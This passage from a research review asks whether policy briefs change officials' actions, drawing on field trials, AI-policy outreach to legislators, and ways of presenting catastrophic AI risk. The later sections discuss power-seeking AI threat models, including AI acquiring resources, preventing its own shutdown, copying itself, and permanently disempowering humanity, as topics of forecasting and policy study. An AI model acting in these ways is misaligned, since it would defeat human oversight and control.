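Later the researchers asked them to choose between two policies the government was considering: treating children for intestinal worms, or building computer labs in schools. Participants chose, read a summary of a randomized trial of the long-run effects of deworming, and chose again. Among those who had studied causal inference, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The change came entirely from people who had expected a smaller benefit than the 13% the trial found. Among those who had read the self-help book, the summary did not move beliefs towards the evidence, and some people's beliefs moved away from it.

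Both groups read the same summary, so comparing them is close to a direct test of whether a brief works better on a trained reader. The difference is very large, and larger than we would expect from how Brazilian officials and American education staff responded to research.

Part of the effect may be that the trained group had learned what their teachers admired. Having just written graded essays in praise of randomized trials, they would know what response was expected to a summary of one. Mehmood and colleagues tried to guard against this by suggesting that participants choose the computer labs, so anyone trying to please the researchers should have moved toward the labs. The trained group also scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher on the academy's regular exams in research methods and public policy four to six months later. They had clearly learned the material, but the exams don't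 show whether they would use it against a superior's wishes.

The training also changed how much participants would pay for different kinds of evidence. They became willing to spend about four times as much public money on a randomized trial as before, and half as much on correlational data. When they had to spend their own money, they would pay only 50% more for a trial. The value they put on advice from senior bureaucrats did not change.

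The 2021 paper measured choices in an exercise. A later conference abstract, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood 2022), reports that in their official duties a year after the course, participants were twice as likely to choose policies backed by trials and gave them three times the funding. If this result holds up, it is the largest effect on official decisions in any of these studies. But it would be the effect of a long compulsory course, which no outside group could give to a minister.

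### Why cities drop ideas that worked

All these trials tested ways to give officials facts they lacked or the skill to judge them. But American cities that already had good local evidence mostly failed to use it.

Between 2015 and 2019, 30 cities ran 73 randomized trials with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that began in the British government. The trials tested nudges, here meaning changes to a letter, postcard, email or text message intended to get more people to do things such as pay a fine or apply for a police job. City staff helped design each message, and the city's lawyers and communications staff often cleared it in advance. Afterwards the company gave the city a plain-language report of a few pages and presented the results to its leaders, so the conditions for a policy brief were close to ideal.

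DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year from March 2021 contacting every department involved to find out what had happened after the trials. Several staff members still remembered the results of their trial, and 14 of the 15 who described them did so correctly. But the cities used a tested message after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%).

| | Trials | Tested message adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Significant improvement | 33 | 30% |
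| Improvement that could be chance | 24 | 25% |
| No improvement, or worse | 16 | 25% |
| Original staff member still in the department | 46 | 33% |
| Original staff member gone | 27 | 19% |
| Changed a message the city already sent | 21 | 67% |
| Created a new message | 52 | 12% |

The last two rows show by far the largest difference. When a city was already sending a letter, someone only had to replace the old wording with the better version before the next mailing. A new letter required someone to draw up the mailing list, find money for postage and remember to send it again the next year, and nobody had that job after the trial. When cities did not adopt a new message, they almost always sent nothing at all. Two of the abandoned messages had improved the outcome by more than 20 percentage points.

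DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. Postage does not explain it, because the gap was nearly the same for emails and other online messages that cost almost nothing to send. The gap also appeared between trials in the same city, so it does not reflect differences in how well cities are run. Academics and other forecasters expected a gap of 11 percentage points on average, but the actual gap was 55.

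Nobody randomized which trials used an existing letter, so something else may explain part of the difference. A city sends letters about things it already cares about, and overdue bills may have mattered more to it than attendance at a public meeting. But the difference remained after every adjustment the researchers made for policy area, effect size and staff seniority.

Evidence may have affected adoption more than the top three rows suggest. With only 73 trials, the five-point gap between successful trials and the rest is compatible with a true gap of about 25 points. Adoption also rose with the size of the effect, from 17% for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% for the third with the largest, although this could also be chance. In five of the six cases where a city had tested several versions and adopted one, it adopted the most effective, so evidence seems to have helped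 cities choose which letter to send once they had decided to send one.

The researchers also asked city staff what would have helped them adopt a successful message. Staff ranked priority from their leaders near the top, ahead of money, training and logistical help, and ranked stronger evidence and simple reminders at the bottom. These are only survey answers, and staff may prefer to blame their bosses, but they fit the pattern of adoption. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities got about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting everything that worked.

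They also reanalyzed the data from Brazil and estimated that evidence about reminder letters persuaded more towns that already sent some communication than towns that did not. They warn that another model could explain the same figures. If their estimate is right, the Brazilian result depended partly on tax offices that already knew how to send letters.

This suggests that writers of briefs should find out what the official's department already does and propose a change to it. A council is more likely to alter a sentence in the tax bills it posts every spring than to start a new mailing, however good the evidence. The brief should probably also say who would do the work.

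### Contact, cost and control

The table sets the randomized trials side by side. The effects are in different units, so they can't be ranked.

| | Contact | Action measured | Who controls it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hjort and colleagues | 45-minute session and printed brief | Town sends tax reminders | Mayor, with the tax office | +3.8 points per mayor invited, +10.3 per mayor attending |
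| Zelizer | One-to-one briefing with one-page reports | Cosponsoring a bill | Legislator alone | +5.4 points |
| Crowley and colleagues | Meetings with researchers over several months | Introducing a bill that refers to research | Legislator's office | 23.3% more offices |
| Scott and colleagues | Up to 75 emails in a year | Posting research language | Legislator alone | 24% more posts |
| Mehmood and colleagues | Book, lectures, essays and workshop | Choosing deworming in an exercise | Participant alone | From 40% to 80% |

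Longer contact does not obviously lead to more action. Congressional offices had months of support and Zelizer's legislators had one meeting, yet his trial was the one that found a clear change in what legislators put their names to. But no two of these trials measured the same action, so the comparison is weak evidence about how long a meeting should be. The trial in Canadian health departments varied the amount of contact, and its emails worked better without a specialist's help.

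The trials varied much less in how demanding the action was than in their contact with officials. A signature, a post and a reminder letter all take little money or effort, and the researchers mostly chose them for that reason. Hjort and colleagues say that they picked a policy that was inexpensive, easy and uncontroversial, and that changed beliefs may not lead to action as readily when a policy is expensive or politically sensitive. None of these trials measured whether officials moved money from one programme to another or voted against their party.

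Officials' control over carrying out a policy probably matters as much as its cost. A legislator can sign a bill the same afternoon, but even a Brazilian mayor, who has considerable personal power, needs the tax office to send the letters. In American cities, staff who knew a message worked often could not make their department keep sending it, and some participants in the 2012 trial had the same problem.

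The 2012 trial and the Spanish trial both support the claim that a single brief from a stranger rarely changes what an official does. In the Spanish trial, even briefs from friendly senders led only about one additional town in 60 to act. Briefs that came with a person to explain them did better, producing roughly one extra action for every 26 mayors invited, or every 19 briefings given. That is still rare, and some of the effect must be due to the person rather than the brief.

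Such briefs can still be worth the money. Inviting 26 mayors to a session at a convention they are already attending costs little, and a town that starts sending reminders may collect more tax every year afterwards. An organisation can also improve these odds by choosing officials who control the decision and asking them to change something they already do. The claim that briefs are worth the money remains untested for expensive or divisive policies, where the effects are probably smaller because the obstacles that stopped American cities from posting a letter would be larger. A trial of the usual kind might never be able to measure those effects, because there are too few finance ministers to fill two groups.

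## Messages about AI policy tested on legislators

The closest thing to a trial of AI briefs on officials took place in late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023), the political scientists Schiff and Schiff describe a field experiment on more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. With a nonpartisan AI think tank, they emailed the offices about AI policy and invited them to a webinar for state legislators that December. They measured whether the offices took an interest but did not measure beliefs about AI.

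### Stories and fact sheets

The researchers randomly sent each office one of six versions of the email, which combined three kinds of content with two framings. The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, only a description of the think tank and a link to its website. The framing stressed either technological competition or ethics. One competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and one ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

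Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. Engagement was 28% higher with expert information than in the control group, and 34% higher with a story. They conclude that the two framings worked equally well, and that stories worked as well as expert information, which surprised them because governments preparing to regulate AI usually try to acquire more technical expertise.

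Both percentages are relative increases in overall engagement. The study's abstract and the researchers' article for a London School of Economics blog don't give separate figures for clicks, registrations and attendance. The absolute effects were probably small. Suppose 3% of the control group engaged, which is about the share of offices that clicked through to Purtle and colleagues' brief on childhood adversity. With about 2,400 offices for each kind of content, there would be 73 engaged offices in the control group, 93 with expert information and 98 with a story. The five-office difference between the last two would be too small to show whether stories or facts work better.

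Some of the increase may also come from what each email linked to, since a think tank's home page is less interesting than a fact sheet or an account of a wrongful arrest. The experiment therefore shows something useful but not very surprising, which is that an email offering something specific attracts more interest than one introducing the sender.

In their blog article, Schiff and Schiff call stories "just as persuasive" as expert information, but they did not ask legislators whether their views had changed. In Dodson and colleagues' obesity trial, officials who read a story were much less likely to say it gave a strong reason to act than officials who read the standard brief. A story that gets officials to open a brief could therefore make its case less convincing once they read it.

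Legislators engaged more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The first pattern is a problem for think tanks, because the legislatures with the least staff most need outside information. But the researchers couldn't randomize either characteristic, and a well-staffed office may just have someone with time to read the email.

None of the example stories was about AI causing a catastrophe. Police had already arrested Williams, and the United States and China were already competing. A brief on catastrophic risk is meant to make officials worry about something that has not happened, so a good response to a story about a wrongful arrest is weak evidence of how they would respond to such a brief. Many legislators in 2021 had also never used a chatbot or heard from an AI lobbyist, and they would have firmer opinions if they received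 the same email today.

A limited search found no later trial that tested messages about AI risk on officials or their staff, though one may exist. Surveys of officials about AI are also rare. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023, identified only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. That earlier study covered 690 local officials and focused on uses such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery.

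*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly gave AI experts one of four readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, which served as a placebo, was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Experts are poor substitutes for legislators here, since many have heard these arguments before, but researchers could easily use the same four readings in a survey of state legislators.

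### How partisan AI had become

The 2021 emails also led to a survey, which Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to answer questions about AI, and 129 offices in 44 states did so by early 2022, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

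Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties also agreed about several risks but disagreed about who should control AI and how the police and military should use it.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
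| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations, such as on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to lighter oversight or self-regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The gaps in the last three rows are too large to be plausibly due to chance. The agreement in the first four is less certain, because the sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 25 percentage points or more. People who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and some may have just read the think tank's emails.

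Jacobson and colleagues also followed four AI bills through state legislatures. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican proposed rules for software that helps courts decide which defendants to release before trial. His bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and some legislators denied that there was any racial bias to fix. He then argued mainly for transparency, dropped the requirement and won unanimous support. In Colorado in 2021, a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote.

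The researchers conclude that legislators cooperate more easily when advocates present AI as a new problem than when they tie it to an old dispute such as racial justice. That is plausible, but the Idaho sponsor changed both the argument and the bill, and some legislators may have voted for the bill because it now required less.

The survey is mildly encouraging for someone writing about catastrophic risk, because legislators of both parties were willing to call AI's risks serious at a time when neither party had a settled position. It is less encouraging for a brief that asks for binding rules on AI companies, because Democrats and Republicans already differed on such rules in 2021. Jacobson and colleagues see signs that the parties have moved further apart since 2022. *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* also found that Democrats and liberal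 lawmakers were more likely to support bills protecting consumers from misuse of AI.

Legislators also said whom they would listen to. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but the two parties were about equally willing to hear from academics on specific questions about AI's ethical or security implications. An academic co-author might therefore be safer than a campaign group for a brief meant for both parties, but this inference relies on what legislators said they would do, which nobody tested.

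### What campaigners count

Most of the evidence on messages about catastrophic AI risk comes from campaigners' own records. The most complete are from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff meet lawmakers, explain why they think such systems could cause human extinction, and ask them to sign a public statement.

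*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 first briefings that García Martínez gave in Britain between September 2024 and February 2026. She spoke to parliamentarians in 126 briefings and only to their staff in the other 14. About 42% of the briefings were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By the end of that period, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement.

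The count has kept rising. By 5 May 2026 there were 125 signatories, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment by members of a group that works with ControlAI (they declare the conflict of interest). In Canada, a single staff member had briefed more than 135 lawmakers by late November, and more than 40 publicly supported a similar campaign, as Ishual (2026), the staff member in question, reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*

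Before the campaign began, staffers and members of parliament told García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians did, so these records refute the prediction even without a control group.

Their beliefs are harder to tell. The statement's first sentence reports that scientists and company heads have *said* that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. It then says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A member who wants AI companies regulated for other reasons could sign it while doubting that AI will kill everyone.

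### Why the counts can't show an effect

Andrea (2026) writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that about half of the British lawmakers ControlAI briefs go on to support its campaign, and that the organisation has "proven" that its approach works. lgonza puts the rate at 48.5% among lawmakers who were not already supporters.

That figure covers only people who agreed to a meeting. A member who accepts an invitation to discuss extinction from AI is probably more worried about it than one who declines. Suppose 160 parliamentarians accept, and 60 of them would have signed if someone had just emailed them the statement. The briefing persuades another 18, so 78 sign, or 49%. ControlAI's records would look the same if none of the 160 would have signed without a briefing and it persuaded all 78. The briefing changed the decisions of 11% of attendees in the first case and 49% in the second.

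Judging by ControlAI's own figures, some parliamentarians seem to have needed little persuading. At a rate of 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, but lgonza reports 125 signatories from "160+" meetings. Unless there were many more than 160 meetings, about 47 people must have signed without a meeting or before one began. Some of them may have followed a colleague ControlAI had briefed, which would still be an effect of the campaign. Others may have agreed with the statement as soon as they saw it.

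The success rate also falls sharply if it includes people who never accepted a meeting. Andrea writes that ControlAI began by contacting all lawmakers in Britain, and lgonza calculates that about 8.9% of the country's parliamentarians signed. That figure is closer to an intention-to-treat effect than 48.5% is, but ControlAI has no control group, so it can't tell how many of the signatories would have signed anyway.

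Comparing the number of supporters before and after the campaign doesn't solve this, because AI was changing too. García Martínez herself credits some of the growth to sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI development, which made the subject feel more immediate. Congress also shifted in the same period, and by September 2026 dozens of its members from both parties were promoting new rules for AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026). ControlAI had the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time staff working on Congress that spring, so most of that shift must have had other causes.

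lgonza and a co-author tried to supply a benchmark by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They calculate that it recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, roughly twice as many as Zero Hour, a small group campaigning for a climate and nature bill. But they count from December 2024, while García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, and counting from then lowers the rate to about 75 a year. The campaigns also asked for different things in different decades. The comparison makes ControlAI look fast for its size, but it can't show what parliamentarians would have done if nobody had briefed them.

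ControlAI could test whether its briefings lead members to sign without turning anyone away. Its three or so British advisers can't meet everyone at once, so they could draw lots to decide which of the members who accept a meeting go first. After three months, and before briefing the rest, they would ask everyone in both groups to sign. With 80 members in each group, the test would reliably detect a difference of about 22 percentage points. The briefings should easily produce a difference that large if they work as well as ControlAI thinks. If supporters recruited colleagues from the waiting group, the effect would look smaller than it was.

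Such a trial wouldn't need a large team. Zelizer's experiment on bills about veterans used the same kind of one-to-one briefing, and he told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that he held the meetings with about 75 legislators himself.

A trial of this kind would still measure signatures rather than changes in policy. Supporters of the campaign have taken part in two House of Lords debates and proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the government to back a ban on superintelligence, and it replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

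### How the public responds

Researchers have tested messages about catastrophic AI risk on the public, and the results depend on what they measured. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi. People who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about the harm AI already does. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. The review points out that institutions could still be distracted. For example, a committee that spends its only hearing on superintelligence has no time left to discuss facial recognition.

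Concern doesn't necessarily make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising people in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and to children were the most effective. Someone may come to think a catastrophe is more likely and still see nothing they can do about it. García Martínez ran into this problem in Parliament, when one member interrupted her to ask what a member could do. She now raises possible next steps earlier in the conversation.

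These results are some evidence of how officials would respond, since Kertzer's comparison found that politicians and the public respond alike in most experiments that have included both. But they don't establish that a brief for officials should lead with jobs and children. A citizen who feels powerless over superintelligence is mostly right, whereas a minister can propose a law and a legislator can at least propose an amendment. A message that leaves the public worried and passive might therefore move an official to act.

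Officials also have advisers, and hear from lobbyists who will respond to whatever a brief claims, while most of the public rarely meets either. Some of those advisers will be AI experts. One study cited in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* found that American voters consider large-scale risks from AI both more likely and more severe than AI experts do. A warning that seems obvious to a member of the public might therefore meet more resistance from an official who can ask one of these experts whether it is true.

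## Compressing an argument about catastrophic AI risk into a brief

No known trial has tested a brief on catastrophic AI risk with officials, so predictions about one have to be based on trials on other subjects. In three trials that got officials to act, Brazilian mayors were asked to send tax reminders, Spanish towns to improve their Wikipedia pages, and American state legislators to cosponsor bills about veterans. A typical brief on AI risk differs from the briefs in those trials in five ways.

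| | Briefs that led to action | Brief on catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Usually a measured effect, such as a 10% rise in tax compliance | A forecast of something that has never happened |
| Agreement among experts | No prominent dispute | Estimates from 0.1% to 25% and beyond |
| Action | Send a letter, edit a page, sign a bill | Sometimes sign a statement, often restrict a large industry |
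| Who decides | One mayor or legislator, with little help | Legislators, ministries, companies and foreign governments |
| Politics | Mostly neutral | Both American parties took the risks seriously in 2021 but disagreed about binding rules |

A writer can change the last three rows by choosing what to ask for and who signs the brief. A committee chair can schedule a hearing on AI risk cheaply and mostly alone, and an academic co-author may make the request look less partisan. But a hearing may do little to reduce the risk.

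The first two rows are harder to change, and they also make the argument hard to shorten. "Reminder letters raised tax compliance by 10% in Peru" is a complete finding that a reader can look up, but a forecast of catastrophe depends on a chain of judgements, most of which a short brief has to leave out.

### What a figure of 5% leaves out

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely AI systems were to permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. He was then at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, which need not involve extinction. He divided the question into six premises, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

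The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, to assess the same premises. Carlsmith reports their May 2023 figures in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The last column below shows what his total would be if he adopted their figure for only the premise in that row.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's total with their figure |
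|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
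| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% | |

Lowering only the fifth premise's probability from 40% to 5% cuts the overall probability to an eighth. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the figure implied by their estimates for the individual premises, so even the same group can give quite different headline figures.

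Carlsmith and the superforecasters also partly agree, although their totals differ. The first four premises multiply to 13.5% for Carlsmith and about 10% for the superforecasters, so both see roughly a one-in-ten chance that power-seeking AI will cause more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. They disagree mainly about whether humanity would then lose control for good and whether that would be a catastrophe, which Carlsmith considers partly a question of ethics. An official who plans for disasters might care more about the chance of trillion-dollar damage than about either total.

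A reader who sees only "a 5% risk of existential catastrophe" can't tell which premise is weakest, or that the figure only covers the period to 2070 and excludes people using AI to seize power. She also can't tell how unstable the figure is. Carlsmith writes that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and that it reached about 40% when he entered high-end figures for the premises.

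In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Doubling the probability of the third premise to 80% would bring the total above 10%, as would raising the first to 85% and the third and fifth to 50% each. A government would want to know which premises had changed, because it would need more safety research if the technical problem is harder and better emergency powers if failures are less likely to be contained. AI progress since 2021 has also made the first premise easier to defend, and treating it as certain would raise the original total to 7.9%.

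Printing all six premises would let officials check the argument, but it could also lead them to underestimate the risk. People may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. They may also judge the later premises without assuming that the earlier ones are true. And because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the six is false, multiplying their probabilities gives only a lower bound on the risk. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that 5% is much too low. Carlsmith acknowledges these problems, but points out that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

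### Giving officials a probability

The shortest version of the argument is a single number, Carlsmith's 5%. Nakajima's experiment suggests that the number's influence would soon fade, and that a sentence about the reasoning behind it might make it last longer. But the explanation in Nakajima's experiment described an admission lottery, which readers could recognise as a fair test. Carlsmith's figure rests on one well-informed person's careful judgement about six questions, so explaining it may help less.

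Officials may also treat the number as more certain than it is, since professionals have shown signs of variance neglect. The best evidence on how policymakers use an uncertain forecast comes from *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017), which draws on interviews with 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference. Over half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

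Each policymaker estimated the probability that the world would warm by less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C or more than 4°C by 2100. The interviewer then described a path for future emissions, showed what 30 climate models predicted for it, and asked for the probabilities again. Everyone saw a box covering 90% of the predictions, with a line at the mean. The researchers randomly assigned people to see only the box, the box with a dot for each model outside it, or the box with a dot for every model.

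After seeing the forecasts, 19% of the policymakers adopted them almost exactly and 61% moved towards them, but on average the distance between a policymaker's probabilities and the forecasts shrank by only about a fifth. Policymakers who saw each model's forecast as a dot were more likely to move closer to the forecasts, except to those for warming of more than 4°C. That exception is discouraging for a brief about catastrophe because it concerns the most extreme outcome. The format made no difference to a comparison group of business students who had prepared for a mock climate negotiation.

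The experiment by Bosetti and colleagues does not quite show that policymakers resisted science, although the researchers consider adopting the forecasts the rational response for anyone without private information about the models. The second question fixed emissions after 2030, which the first had left open. The researchers acknowledge that some policymakers may have kept answering the first question because they didn't expect emissions to follow the stated path. No group answered the second question without seeing forecasts, so we also don't know how much the new question alone would have changed people's answers.

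Only 18% of the policymakers gave initial probabilities that added up to 100%, and the researchers had to rescale the rest. These policymakers discuss climate forecasts as part of their job, so an official who is new to AI risk may not know how to interpret a figure like "5%".

A brief on AI could likewise print a dot for each expert's estimate instead of one average, which would at least show the spread. But the climate models all used the same emissions, while AI experts make different assumptions about what companies will build and how governments will react. An official could reasonably give the AI dots less weight, or she could pick the one she likes.

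In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) doubts that a single probability is the right summary of the risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He argues that most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. He imagines a die with a star on one side, blanks on two, and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six, but someone judging only by the visible sides would put it at one in three.

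So two experts can both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25% and mean very different things. The first might be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't. The second might be 0.1% certain that it will happen, 0.3% certain that it won't, and ignorant about the other 99.6%. She gets 25% because 0.1 is a quarter of 0.1 plus 0.3. Lohn wants policymakers to ask, whenever they hear a probability, how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

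A writer could answer both questions in two sentences, though nobody has tested what officials would do with the answers. Vivalt and Coville's participants moved money from a programme to research when they saw wide intervals around its results. Admitting how little anyone knows about AI catastrophe might likewise lead officials to fund studies instead of passing laws, an outcome some campaigners would count as a failure.

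There is still a good argument for keeping the number. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict major risks, says that policy disagreements are harder to discuss when nobody states a probability (80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). One official who calls the risk "significant" may mean 1% and another may mean 30%. Carlsmith published his figures for much the same reason. A brief can follow both Karger's advice and Lohn's by giving a number and saying how little evidence supports it.

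### Naming experts

Another way to shorten the argument is to say who believes it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

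Lee's experiment suggests that such an appeal could work, but Lee chose issues on which experts largely agreed. Lohn points out that prominent experts disagree about AI catastrophe, so an opponent can answer one list of names with another. None of the trials described so far gave officials two competing lists. Some of the best-known signatories run AI companies, which could make them seem unusually candid or eager to advertise how powerful their products are.

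Citing a survey spares a brief's writer from choosing which experts to name, but the writer must still choose which statistic to report. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A campaigner could accurately write that researchers put the risk at 16% on average, and a sceptic could as accurately write that at least half of them put it at 5% or less.

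The statement's wording hides this disagreement, because someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it. This is less misleading if both would support the same policy. An official deciding whether to pay for safety testing may not need to know which of them is right, but one deciding whether to halt a whole line of research probably does.

It is also unclear which experts officials should trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both superforecasters and specialists in a 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters had given the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. For AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, the figures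 were 2.3% and 8.6%. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk slightly less weight, because someone can underestimate AI's capabilities and still be right that people will keep control of it.

### What eight weeks of argument changed

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether experts would agree more if they took the time to understand each other. Their study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, included 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

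Participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. Over that time, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Even that small change had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in an earlier tournament also did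 little to change each other's views in four months of discussion.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The groups disagreed mostly about when things might go wrong. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a halving of the population, the estimates were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Several sceptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high, and one argued that a 1% chance of most people dying justifies the same policies as a 25% chance.

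If 80 hours of argument barely changed these sceptics' minds, a three-page brief is unlikely to persuade a ministerial adviser who has already considered the argument and rejected it. But the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, and many officials have no settled view. In the 2012 trial, only readers without an opinion clearly responded to the brief.

Kestin and Soares found a similar pattern at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Eighty-nine people answered a survey before and after. The 15 who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk by an average of 12 percentage points. The average estimate among the ten self-described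 experts fell by four points, but only two of them changed their answers.

This is weak evidence about officials. The audience had chosen to attend, and its median estimate was around 50% before anyone spoke. There was no control group, the speaker helped write up the results, and respondents may have wanted to please him. The newcomers also became much more confident in their answers, which doesn't seem justified by one hour with an advocate, even one who faced some good questions, when specialists disagree this widely.

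### One mechanism or one documented result

Rosenberg's sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps, but expected to change their estimates if someone demonstrated dangerous abilities in a real system. One of the most useful questions the groups identified was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

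This suggests that a brief for sceptical readers should concentrate on something already observed. The effect might still be small. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to the METR question to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. They illustrate how much a relatively informative question can matter with a sceptic whose estimate of the risk starts at 1%. His estimate would rise to 3.4% if the warning sign appeared and fall to 0.4% if it didn't.

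A writer could instead explain one mechanism, such as why an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire resources and prevent people from shutting it down. An official can follow this without any statistics and, given Nakajima's result, might remember it. But the mechanism covers only the middle of Carlsmith's argument, and a sceptic could accept it and still doubt that such a system would ever defeat attempts to stop it.

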